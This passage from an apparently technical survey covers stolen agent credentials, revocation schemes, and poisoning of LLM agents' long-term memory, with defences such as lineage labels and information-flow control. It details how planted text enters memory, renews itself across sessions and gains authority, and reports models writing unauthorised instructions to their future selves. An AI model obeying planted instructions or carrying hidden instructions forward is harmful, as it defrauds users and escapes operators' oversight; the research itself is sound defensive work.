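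At first Salesloft said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. An operator who revokes only the credentials known to be stolen may therefore miss others that the thief also has.

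Who could cancel the access also depended on how a customer had connected Drift. Salesloft invalidated the OAuth tokens (OAuth is the standard behind most "allow this app" buttons) by replacing keys that it managed centrally. But customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves in each service.

Cloudflare (2025), a network security company that used Drift, published a timeline of its own case. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days finding out what it contained. On 17 August, they exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft cut off the access on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August.

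Larsen and colleagues believe the thief mainly wanted more credentials, because the thief searched the exported data for keys and passwords. Customers sometimes paste keys or logs into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 API tokens when it searched the records stolen from it. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. This is the propagation stage in Kenney and colleagues' chain, in which a key pasted to solve a small problem stays in stored text until a thief searches it.

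Cloudflare also began replacing the secrets for its connected services every week. In its timeline of the theft, about four and a half days passed between the first login and the export, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65% chance (4.5 ÷ 7) of falling between them. Even then, it would have stopped the export only if the thief couldn't also take the new secret from Drift. If the thief had exported everything on first login, the replacement would probably have come too late.

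### Context.ai and Vercel

A similar theft in 2026 began at Context.ai, a small company whose AI office software could connect to users' Google accounts. Trend Micro traces it to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February. In its *Security Update*, Context.ai says it detected and stopped an intrusion into its Amazon servers in March, hired investigators and shut the servers down. In April it learned that the intruder had probably also taken some users' access tokens.

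One of those users worked at Vercel, which hosts websites and other software. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that the employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permission. Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into their Vercel account, and from there reached one of the company's internal environments. The attacker then decrypted customers' environment variables, except those customers had marked as sensitive, which Vercel stores in a form that people can't read back.

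Shutting down Context.ai's servers couldn't by itself disable a copied token, because Google decides whether to accept it. Vercel similarly warned its customers that deleting a project or an account wouldn't remove the risk, since stolen keys might still open their databases and other systems. It told them to replace the keys before deleting anything. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, about six months after announcing it.

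The thieves in these two cases broke into companies that ran AI tools, and neither account mentions prompt injection. A credential broker running alongside each customer's own agent would not have protected the tokens that Salesloft or Context.ai held. Narrower permissions on those tokens would have helped, and so would binding them to keys the intruders couldn't copy or use.

### Stopping a credential within seconds

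An expiry date doesn't help an operator who wants to stop an agent immediately. A valid signature and expiry date show that a credential is genuine and unexpired, but *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that they don't show whether someone has revoked it. To find out, a service has to ask the issuer or get a recent signed statement of the credential's status, and both require a working connection to the issuer.

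*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a scheme for agents that start other agents. The parent agent regularly signs a short message, called a heartbeat, and its child agents must include a recent heartbeat whenever they use their credentials. A service checks the heartbeat with the parent's public key and its own clock, without contacting anyone. The operator can stop all the children by stopping the parent.

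The time for which a child's credential can still work after that is at most

W_max + Δh + ε

where W_max is the maximum age of heartbeat that a service accepts, Δh is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the largest clock error. W_max is easy to confuse with the lifetime of the credential, which doesn't appear in the formula. Deochake suggests a lifetime as long as 24 hours, because a credential without a fresh heartbeat is useless anyway.

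The interval appears in the formula because services count time in whole steps. Suppose the parent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and services accept heartbeats up to three steps old, so W_max is 30 seconds. The parent sends heartbeat 10 at second 100, and the operator stops the parent immediately afterwards. Services accept that heartbeat during steps 10 to 13 and reject it once step 14 begins at second 140. The children can therefore continue for 40 seconds, or 41 if a service's clock is a second slow.

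With these settings, the longest delay Deochake measured was 39.2 seconds. With an 8-second limit, a basic test took 7.8 seconds, but a test with three levels of agents took 8.16 seconds, slightly over the limit.

Another test compared the scheme with ordinary one-hour tokens. Five agents were calling tools continuously when the operator stopped their parent. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of the hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 in 11.9 seconds and none after that. An agent with a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors kept trying, but all ten of its attempts failed.

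The scheme also stops honest agents from working if no heartbeats arrive for 40 seconds. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats at random, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Someone who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and the operator then has to tell every service to stop accepting that key.

A thief who has copied a child's key and can obtain fresh heartbeats can work alongside the real child for as long as the parent runs. In Deochake's test, services refused both 13.2 seconds after the parent stopped. But the formula counts only the delay after the operator acts. If the purchasing assistant's operator takes 14 days to notice a problem, cutting the final delay from an hour to 40 seconds barely shortens the total delay.

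The five agents made about four calls a second, so they could have made about 160 in 40 seconds. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) therefore proposes limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential. After n uses, the agent has to request a new one, and the issuer refuses if the operator has revoked the agent's access. The agent can therefore perform at most n actions with that credential after revocation, however fast it works. None of 120 experimental runs exceeded the limit. The limit applies to each permission separately, so an agent with five permissions and ten uses of each could still perform up to 50 actions after revocation.

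### Noticing sooner

Operators can notice an attack sooner by planting decoy credentials, which have no legitimate use. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested this with AI agents that attacked a server. When an agent used a decoy, the server immediately revoked only that agent's access. Three agents lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the server offered them the decoy, and the server refused their next 58 requests.

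In another run, the server revoked a legitimate agent's access by mistake. The agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the decoy and used it instead. Decoys also catch only attackers who look for credentials. If a planted note makes the purchasing assistant pay a false invoice through its usual connection, the assistant will never touch a decoy.

### What can outlive a revoked token

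If the operator revokes the assistant's main token on day 75, the assistant may already have used it to obtain a second token for another agent or to set up a weekly payment. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that either can continue after the first token stops working. Some services also check the token only when they accept a job, not when they carry it out, so a payment the assistant submitted on day 74 could still go out on day 76. The operator therefore needs a list of everything that started from the revoked token, and has to treat any item whose status is unclear as still active.

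Some agents that received authority from the assistant may also have permission from elsewhere, so the operator can't cancel them all. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking the particular grant of permission instead. For example, an agent that tracks deliveries might have one permission from the purchasing assistant and another from the warehouse manager. It would keep working if the operator withdrew the assistant's grant, but would have to stop if it lost both, even if the grants came from different companies.

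This makes it risky to consider revocations one at a time. An operator might list the agents that would lose all their permissions without the assistant's grant, then do the same for the manager's grant. The delivery agent is on neither list, because in each case it still has the other grant. If the operator withdraws both grants and stops only the listed agents, the delivery agent keeps running with no valid permission. VERA therefore requires the system to work out the combined effect.

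Services may also save time by reusing the result of an earlier token check. If an email service reuses results for five minutes and the operator revokes a token one second after a check, the service will accept the token for another 4 minutes and 59 seconds. *Provable Authority* would set a maximum age for each piece of evidence according to the risk of the action. A service could then accept a check several minutes old when the assistant reads a calendar, but require a new one before every payment. Restoring the assistant from a saved copy raises a related problem, because the copy may contain approvals that the assistant has already used.

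## What changes when the attacker can write to the agent's memory?

Replacing a stolen token ends the thief's access, but planted text is harder to get rid of because the agent itself carries it from one session to the next. The recovery methods from cryptography mostly deal with an attacker who stole a secret and then lost contact with the victim, while someone who plants text in an agent's memory may never have stolen a secret.

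### Memory as a chain of updates

Let M(t) be the agent's memory at the start of session t. Let x(t) be the record of that session, including the user's requests, the documents and tool results the agent read, and what the agent did. The memory at the start of the next session is then

M(t+1) = U(M(t), x(t))

where U is the update. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, use a model of this kind, in which U can stand for any mixture of extracting facts, merging notes and rewriting summaries. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, write nearly the same equation and treat the update as the main point of attack.

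U should produce notes that preserve the meaning of what the agent read, so anyone who writes part of x(t) may also be writing part of M(t+1). The key chain in the Double Ratchet also combines an old state with a new input, but its key derivation function scrambles the input, so even someone who chooses the input can't choose the next key. In many agents, a language model performs the update with the attacker's text in its input, so that text can influence what the model keeps and how the model describes it, as well as supplying some of the content.

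One more step shows why a clean session doesn't undo the damage:

M(t+2) = U(M(t+1), x(t+1))

Even if the attacker adds nothing to x(t+1), their text is already in M(t+1). And x(t+1) includes the agent's own actions, which the memory has influenced. Suppose the purchasing assistant has a false note that supplier A now takes payment into a new account. It pays an invoice into that account and the day's summary records the payment, so a real payment now supports the false note. A single unpredictable input to a key chain is enough to exclude a thief, but clean inputs to the agent's memory leave the old text in place unless the update happens to drop it.

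A memory update can also go wrong without an attacker. According to *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September that some of its models had written unauthorised instructions into compaction summaries during training and had followed some of them in later contexts.

### How outside text gets into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four routes by which agents write to long-term memory:

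- An outside text tells the agent outright to remember something, and the agent does so.
- The operator has told the agent to save anything relevant, and the agent judges a planted statement to be relevant.
- The agent compacts a long conversation and includes planted text in the summary.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including a step the attacker introduced.

Only the first of these routes needs anything that looks like a command. On the others, the model selects what to store, so a plausible false statement may be enough. The agent then tends to treat the stored statement as trusted knowledge, because most systems don't reliably record where a memory came from.

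Dash and colleagues built 3,240 test cases, each with text planted in material the agent handled during an ordinary task. After the session, a language model judged whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's instruction. The researchers then raised a related subject in a new session to see whether the stored text affected the agent. They tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the same model.

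Averaged over the types of attack, OpenClaw stored the planted instruction in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Of the stored instructions, 17% affected the later session in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall attack success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from how they handle memory. Hermes has a looser rule about what to save and compacts sooner. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. The contrast was greatest for false statements that contained no command, of which OpenClaw stored 8% and Hermes 65%. These design choices help an agent remember useful things, so tightening them would lose some of that benefit. It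 is uncertain how far the figures apply to other models, and in the email and web tasks the agent received the planted text directly, in a block labelled as external data, instead of fetching it.

### From a document to an action in a later session

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) followed planted memories through three stages. They made 700 pairs, each combining a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with a false memory an attacker might want an assistant to hold. In 500 pairs the false memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, and in the other 200 it was meant to make an agent take some action. They counted an attempt as successful only if the assistant stored a memory with the intended meaning.

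When the assistant controlled its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the 500 false preferences and 91.5% of the 200 action memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%. Rates were usually lower when a separate program wrote the memories. That program saw only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so the planted text had to appear in the reply to be stored.

*Bad Memory* gives some contrary evidence. In its tests, text planted in outside content rarely made two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, overwrite their own instruction files. The paper didn't pursue these attacks very far, while Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to improve their planted text. The agents may also treat an instruction file as more privileged than a list of facts about the user.

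For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues ran new sessions without the original document. On tasks related to the planted memory, agents took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. This range covers only cases in which the planted memory had reached the agent's context. To get comparable figures for every model, the researchers told the models to save the false memories directly. If a model refused, they used a version that a more compliant model had saved. The 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is therefore the rate after a kind of write that rarely succeeded.

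The chance that an attack works from beginning to end is

P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | stored and retrieved)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Pulipaka and colleagues also measured the whole sequence for five models, with one fixed attack and 100 related agent tasks per model:

| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Acted on, if retrieved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
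| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has by far the lowest overall rate. Its rates in the two middle columns are the highest, but they are based on only three stored memories, all of which the agent later retrieved and acted on. On unrelated tasks, no model's overall rate exceeded 5%.

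Multiplying figures from separate experiments can also mislead, because a change that helps at one stage may hurt at another. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four published attacks on four memory systems, using 100 cases. Rewording the planted text to make it easier to find lowered the share of cases in which its meaning survived storage from 59.4% to 47.3%. Searches found the text in 93.1% of cases when it was stored unchanged, but only 77.9% after the memory system processed it. If the stages were independent, multiplying the two higher figures would suggest that 55% of attempts get through both stages, while multiplying the two lower ones would suggest 37%.

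Zang and colleagues then ran complete attacks with mem0 as the memory. Across three agent frameworks, the method from *Hidden in Memory* succeeded in 31% to 39% of tasks and the one from *Zombie Agents* in 13% to 15%. Text they designed with the whole sequence of stages in mind succeeded in an average of 73.4% of tasks across 12 combinations of agent and memory. Without any planted text, the agents did what the attacker wanted in only 0.35% of tasks. Losses between the stages are therefore not a dependable defence against an attacker who plans for the whole sequence, though they do hinder a careless one.

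### Text that renews itself

Some agents keep only their most recent history, so anything they read should eventually drop out. In Yang and colleagues' *Zombie Agents*, agents with this sliding-window memory read planted text during three rounds of tasks, then did 20 rounds of unrelated work. Ordinary injections disappeared soon after the window filled. A self-renewing injection remained in every round because it made the agent bring the text back into the window with every action.

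Planted text can persist even if the agent copies it only some of the time. Suppose the window holds eight rounds, and in each round the text has a one in four chance of making the agent write a new copy. The text disappears only if the agent goes eight rounds without copying it, which has probability 0.75^8, or about 10%. Otherwise, the new copy stays in the window for another eight rounds.

When an agent searches a large memory store, planted text doesn't drop out of a window, but it has to compete with everything else in the store to be retrieved. In this setting, the self-renewing method left about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. A search that returned 50 memories included about 23 of those copies, even though the tasks were unrelated. However, these agents went through 300 rounds of tasks that led them to the malicious page, so the result applies to a heavily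 exposed agent, not one that read a single bad document.

An agent's ordinary work can also spread planted text into new memories, as *MemoryDojo* shows. In its benchmark, agents carry out sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with a new context for each task and a memory shared across them. The attacker's text appears in only one tool result. The benchmark distinguishes memories written during that task from later ones that repeat the planted text. For example, an agent might obey a planted instruction and then save a record of having done so.

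The table gives results for five memory systems. Each was tested on 93 sequences of tasks from one domain, with text tuned to that system. The model was GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column adds up the sessions that retrieved a later copy, with or without the original.

| Memory system | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | Sequences in which it obeyed at least once | Share of poisoned retrievals that included a later copy |
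|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 71.0% | 62.8% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 30.1% | 37.3% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 50.5% | 53.5% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 39.8% | 46.1% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 66.7% | 52.3% |

If an operator had deleted only the memories from the first session, many of these later sessions might still have retrieved the poisoned instruction. Several matching notes can also make the instruction look like established practice.

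Copies can also end up outside the memory. In *Bad Memory*, the researchers planted a rule that every new program file must include code to print the user's private key. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed in 6 of 10 first sessions and, two sessions later, in all 10. *Bad Memory* attributes the increase to the program file from the first session, which already contained the code and made it look normal.

### Which cryptographic assumptions fail

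Text planted in the agent's memory doesn't make new keys easier to predict, because the operating system generates them randomly. New keys stop an attacker who needs to know a secret, but a planted instruction works without one. If the operator re-encrypts the memory under a new random key, the harness still decrypts it for the next session, and the agent reads the same instruction.

Reliable erasure still protects deleted records, since even a hijacked agent can't read them once their encryption keys are gone. Records still in use are less safe, because the attacker could have the agent copy a note into another file before the note is due to be deleted. If the agent chooses what to delete, planted text could influence that choice too, so an operator who relies on erasure should leave the schedule to a program that doesn't read the notes.

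The assumption of an honest update procedure fails most clearly. In a key chain, the update is a fixed program, and the data it processes can't change the rules it follows. When a language model performs U, the rules and the data aren't separated in this way. Canetti and colleagues said that recovery is impossible if an attacker can modify the recovery code. Planted text that tells the model to copy it into every summary can have much the same effect as modifying that code, even though it doesn't alter the model.

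Most agents have components that this attacker can't alter, such as the harness, the credential broker and the model. These could serve as a root of trust, but the agent judges new information partly by what is in its memory. A false note about supplier A's bank details works like the fake public keys in Canetti and colleagues' example. When a forged invoice arrives with the same details, the agent checks it against the note and finds a match.

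Digital signatures solve only part of this problem. If the harness signs each note the agent writes and checks the signature before loading it, it will reject a note that a malicious software package inserted directly into the memory file. But it will accept a note the agent wrote after reading a poisoned document, because the signature is valid and can't show whether the agent was misled.

An agent acting in good faith can make a memory attack worse. *Bad Memory* describes a case in which a project preferences file contained a planted instruction to install an outdated software package with known security flaws. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it took the instruction to be legitimate and moved it into the main instruction file, which Codex loads automatically at the start of every session. A signature on that file would have been valid, and the instruction would have had more authority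 than before.

The last assumption is that interference stops for a while. Someone with stolen keys has to keep interfering with the messages between Alice and Bob to prevent their protocol from recovering, but planted text interferes with every session that loads it, even after the attacker has gone. The operator could block the supplier's email address and stop opening its documents, but the next session would still start from a memory based partly on the supplier's document. A clean session would have to exclude that text and everything the agent had derived from it.

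### 336 new tokens in 14 days

Rotation has the same weakness. Suppose the purchasing assistant uses one-hour tokens and renews them around the clock. From the end of day 60 to the end of day 74, it receives

14 × 24 = 336

tokens in succession. A thief who copied one of them could use it for at most an hour, but the hijacked assistant can use all 336. The authorisation server has no reason to refuse any of the renewals, because they come from the right assistant.

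The assistant handles 560 turns in that time and has a valid token in every one. If the operator shortened the token lifetime to six minutes, the assistant would receive 3,360 tokens, and the attacker would have just as much influence over it. A credential broker wouldn't change this, since it would attach each new token to the hijacked assistant's requests.

Rotating the token still disables any copies that the agent leaked, but it can't heal the agent because it doesn't change the agent's memory, M(t). Restarting the program doesn't heal the agent either if the new process loads the same notes. A new model might handle the notes differently, but it would still receive them.

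### Does the agent ever heal by itself?

Planted text often has no lasting effect, so an operator might reasonably hope that the problem will go away. In the tests, sometimes the text faded from memory or the harness never retrieved it, and sometimes the model ignored it or recognised and deleted it.

Rewriting an agent's history before storing it can remove text that an attacker has planted. The attack in *Zombie Agents* succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its raw history, about 12% when it stored written reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it stored refined lessons from experience. *Zombie Agents* does not accept rewriting as a defence, because the agent still sometimes turned the attack into a lasting rule.

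In *MemoryDojo*, planted text also lost influence over sequences of up to 60 tasks from several domains, with agents using four of the five memory systems obeying it less often as more tasks passed. Agents using Letta kept obeying it about 15% of the time, probably because Letta puts part of its memory into every session.

Agents were better protected when their memory already held a lot of harmless material. The next table compares agents that started with an empty memory to agents that started with about 50 conversations in memory. Each figure comes from 124 runs, covering 31 mixed sequences with four different attacks.

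| Memory system | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed, empty start | Same, with earlier conversations | Runs in which it obeyed at least once, with earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

Letta went from the worst result to the best when its memory held harmless conversations from before the attack. Those memories may have affected which new information it promoted to the part of memory that every session sees. This is the strongest evidence that some agents can recover from poisoning without help, but it shows only that a full memory resists new poison, not that later work removes it. In the other four systems, the agent obeyed the attacker at a low rate per task, but still did so at least once in 13% to 45% of runs.

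Whether the harness retrieves planted text depends on the search method as well as the task. Pulipaka and colleagues compared two methods on agent tasks unrelated to the planted memory. When a language model selected the relevant memories, it included the planted one in 13% to 19% of cases. A search that always returned the five closest matches from a store of 40 to 60 memories included it in 98% to 99% of cases. They suggest that planted instructions about how to work are worded like many requests to an agent.

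Models that ignored planted memories usually did so silently. GPT-5.4 didn't act on the planted memory in 103 of 200 agent tasks and openly refused it in only 6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused more often, in 49 of 134 tasks. Silently ignoring a planted memory may prevent harm in that session, but the user gets no warning and the text stays in memory.

Even an open warning doesn't guarantee removal. In *Bad Memory*, Claude Opus 4.7 never obeyed the rule about printing the private key, and it told the user that the rule was unsafe. Yet the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten sequences in which the researchers repeated the attack. A user who then switched to a cheaper model could be at risk, because Haiku 4.5 obeyed the same rule in 8 of 10 single sessions. (With only ten trials, a low rate of obedience could go unseen.)

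Some models repaired their own memory. GPT-5.2 removed the private-key rule in all ten sequences and GPT-5.5 in eight, and both wrote a new rule against code that exposes secrets. But none of the four models, including the two Claude models, removed the instruction to install the outdated package, which was still somewhere in the memory files at the end of all 40 sequences. An instruction to print a private key looks suspicious by itself, but a request for a particular package version looks like ordinary project information, as a planted change to a supplier's bank details probably would.

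Post-compromise security gives a more specific condition for recovery. In Garratt's construction, one session without interference from the attacker is enough for recovery, and the proof covers every attacker of the kind it describes. These tests give only rates for particular models, memory systems and texts, and an attacker can choose text whose effect fades slowly. An operator who relies on natural recovery also can't tell when it has happened.

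The purchasing assistant had 60 days of history when it read the poisoned document, so the results for agents with earlier conversations fit it better. If those rates applied to it, and each turn counted as one task, it would follow the planted text in about 30 of its 560 turns with Memora, about 9 with Graphiti and none with Letta.

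## Can stored text be prevented from gaining authority it should not have?

A planted note can affect later sessions only if it is written to memory, so an operator might try to block harmful writes. This is difficult because the agent makes both harmful and useful writes itself, with the same permissions. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested how far an operating system can help with this. They call the stored files that influence the agent's later behaviour, namely its memory, instructions and configuration, self-state. In their attacks, someone has already misled the agent, which then changes these files.

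### Two writes that look the same

Suppose that on day 60 the purchasing assistant adds two lines to its memory file, one recording that a supplier closes in August and the other recording a false bank account for supplier A. At the operating system level, the same program, running under the same user account, adds a short line to the same file in both cases.

Chen and colleagues write π(x) for the information a defence receives about an operation x. If a is a harmful write, ℓ is a legitimate one, and

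π(a) = π(ℓ)

then a rule that uses only this information has to allow both or block both. A defence that also knew where the text came from might be able to tell them apart.

The researchers classified attacks by the kind of file, the type of change and its size. Leaving out combinations that don't apply gives 23 types: nine for memory, nine for instructions and five for configuration. They then ran 55 attacks. In 35, planted text led a model to change its own files, and in the other 20 the researchers made the change directly with the agent's permissions. For comparison, they also recorded ordinary coding, knowledge work, operations and general assistance.

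The table shows how four of the nine detectors performed on the attacks and on 60 ordinary runs.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changed files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Events that match fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| CART, a decision tree | Unusual features of a write | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

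The agent changed its own files in 32 of the ordinary runs, and AIDE flagged exactly those runs. It was detecting changes, whether or not they were attacks. The decision tree raised few false alarms, but it could assess only 23 of the attacks because the others produced no write it could measure.

The system's logs were more useful for establishing what had happened. In all 21 attacks and all 21 matching clean runs, they recorded which file had changed and that the agent had changed it. That would help an investigator, but it doesn't distinguish an attack from normal work.

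### Backups the agent can't reach

Chen and colleagues also tested recovery from backups stored under the agent's own user account and under a separate, protected account. Both restored the files after an ordinary attack, but only the protected backups survived when the attack also destroyed every backup the agent could reach. In a further test with protected storage, the system restored the original files exactly after all eight attacks.

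Each restore in the main test also removed one legitimate update the researchers had made after the backup. In practice, the loss depends on the workload. Sessions changed an average of 0.15 to 2.09 self-state files across the four workloads. The researchers also knew which backup was clean, whereas an operator would have to find out.

### Read-only files and human approval

An operator can make some files read-only, but ordinary file permissions don't fully protect them. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of changing or removing a memory file. Marking the file read-only stopped the agent from writing to it directly, but the agent could still delete it, replace it, or restore its own write permission. Making the administrator the file's owner prevented only the last of these. Three stronger controls (Linux's immutable flag and the security tools AppArmor and Landlock) blocked all six methods,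 but they also blocked an update the operator had approved.

That drawback is acceptable for files the agent does not need to change, such as its main instructions. In the *Bad Memory* case where GPT-5.2 moved a planted instruction into the file that Codex loads every session, making that file immutable would have prevented the move, but the instruction would have remained in the preferences file where it started.

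Because the agent needs to update its notes, Chen and colleagues suggest an update broker, a trusted program that makes the changes on the agent's behalf and can take into account the current task and the file's purpose. They did not test one. Lin and colleagues ask whether each write has an authenticated source and proper authorisation, so that outside text can't enter memory as if the user had endorsed it.

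The buyer could approve each note before the purchasing assistant saves it, but if the assistant saves one note per turn, the buyer would have to review 40 notes a day, or 560 from day 61 through day 74. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that repeated approval requests can cause confirmation fatigue and give attackers a chance to manipulate the person approving.

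Even an attentive buyer can't tell a false bank account from a real one by reading the note. They need to check another source, such as by calling supplier A on a number the company already had. It is therefore more practical to ask for approval only before the actions that matter most, such as changing standing instructions or paying a new account.

### Labels that limit what text can cause

Another approach is to let the agent store and read untrusted text but limit what that text can cause. Information-flow control does this by labeling each piece of data and passing the label on to anything derived from it. Costa and colleagues applied it to agents in a system called FIDES.

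In the simplest version, data is labeled either trusted or untrusted, and a combination is trusted only if every part of it is. The system gives anything the model writes the combined label of everything in the model's context, because it can't reliably tell which parts the model used. Before the agent takes a consequential action, such as sending money, a fixed program checks the label and blocks the action if it depends on untrusted data.

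To keep attackers from forging the labels, Bhattarai and Vu propose that a trusted component assign them based on the channel the text came through. Developers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and user input separately, instead of trying to tell them apart afterward.

Under these rules, a single supplier email would make the whole conversation untrusted and block later payments. To avoid this, FIDES can store the email in a variable and show the main model only the variable's name. The model can then forward the email without reading it. If the task requires information from the email, a second model with no tools can read it and answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer lets the attacker convey at most one bit of information, so the operator may choose to let the agent act on it.

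Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks against agents that use tools. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Attacks still worked against FIDES without the policy checks, so hiding text in variables was not enough alone.

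CaMeL, another early system of this kind, restricts how untrusted data can affect the steps of a program. *SPA* (2026), a later system designed for agents that keep state between requests, also labels decisions. If an agent makes a payment only when a supplier's message meets some condition, the payment inherits the message's untrusted label, even if the account and amount came from trusted data.

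### Labels that last between sessions

FIDES discards its labels at the end of a run, so if the agent has saved a summary of an untrusted document, the next session receives the summary without a label. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) instead stores a label with every memory and signs the two together, so that nobody can change the label later without detection.

It also keeps the memory's lineage, a list of its parents with a weight from 0 to 1 for how much each one contributed. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, with higher numbers meaning less trust. The level of a new memory c is

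trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

where w is the weight and τ is a threshold. For example, suppose a summary draws on the buyer's message, at level 0 with weight 0.8, and a supplier's document, at level 3 with weight 0.5. If τ is 0.3, both parents count and the summary gets level 3.

Ouyang and Hou tested this over two sessions. In the first, the agent summarised an outside vendor's document and saved the summary. In the second, it saw only the summary and tried to send an email that the document had prompted. A system that checked only signatures allowed the email, but MemLineage blocked it. This test was scripted. When the researchers ran the task with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

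The researchers also tested MemLineage on six banking tasks from AgentDojo, using an agent set up to trust the output of its tools. The agent made the attacker's payment in all six tasks without MemLineage and in none with it. When MemLineage only blocked the payment, the agent completed two of the six original tasks. When it replaced the attacker's account or amount with values from a trusted bill, the agent completed four. The researchers told the system which bills to trust, but a real deployment would need a way to establish this.

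The weights are the weak point. In the default mode, if the lineage contains no parent above the threshold, MemLineage treats the memory as trusted. Ouyang and Hou demonstrated three ways in which this can go wrong:

- The agent saves a note without recording the untrusted document as a parent.
- The document appears as a parent, but with a weight of 0.20 when the threshold is 0.3.
- The weights shrink over a chain of summaries. If the first link has weight 0.9 and each later one has 70% of the previous weight, the fifth has 0.9 × 0.7^4 = 0.22, and the untrusted label disappears.

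An operator can avoid the second and third failures by giving every retrieved item full weight, much as the sound rule for erasing memories does, but this makes more memories untrusted. A stricter mode fixes the first failure by refusing sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parents, but in one of the four benign workflows it also blocked an action based on a legitimate reminder the user had saved directly.

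### Why a summary shouldn't raise a claim's authority

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that a memory's authority should depend only on its origin, not on its wording or on links that can go missing. Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise a memory's authority without genuine approval, for example by having the agent summarise a claim, getting a trusted tool to return it, or planting it in several places so that it seems well supported.

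Louck's system, TMA-NM, assigns authority to each memory when it is stored. Information from the user or a trusted tool may justify an action, the agent's own notes may inform its answers, and outside text may not justify any consequential action. Anything derived from outside text has the same restriction, whoever wrote it.

Some outside information has to become usable eventually, for example when a supplier changes banks. TMA-NM therefore allows an action based on outside text if two independent trusted sources confirm the important value, such as the account number, or if the user approves the specific action.

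### One supplier claim, from document to blocked payment

Under this rule, the false claim about supplier A's bank account would go through these steps:

1. On day 60, the assistant reads a document stating that supplier A has a new account. The monitor, a program outside the model, labels the text as external, with no authority to justify an action.
2. That evening, the assistant writes in its daily summary that supplier A has changed its bank details. The assistant is the author of the summary, but one of its inputs was external, so the claim still has no authority.
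3. On day 65, the assistant passes the new account number to an internal contacts tool, which repeats the number in its answer. The tool is trusted, but its input wasn't, so the answer has no authority either. A second document from the same sender doesn't help.
4. On day 70, an invoice is due. The assistant loads the summary and proposes a payment to the new account.
5. The monitor reads the account number in the payment request and finds that it came from untrusted memory. The company's supplier register still lists the old account, and no other trusted source confirms the new one.
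6. The buyer hasn't approved this payment, so the monitor blocks it.

If supplier A really had changed banks, staff could update the register after their own checks, and the bank could confirm the account holder. The monitor would then allow the payment because it had two independent sources. Or the buyer could approve the payment. That approval would cover one payment of a fixed amount to a fixed account, and the monitor would reject the payment if either changed.

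### How well the rule worked

Louck compared TMA-NM with other kinds of defence on eight models. The table shows how often an attack led to a harmful action, first when the planted text was stored directly and then after one of the three methods was used to raise its authority.

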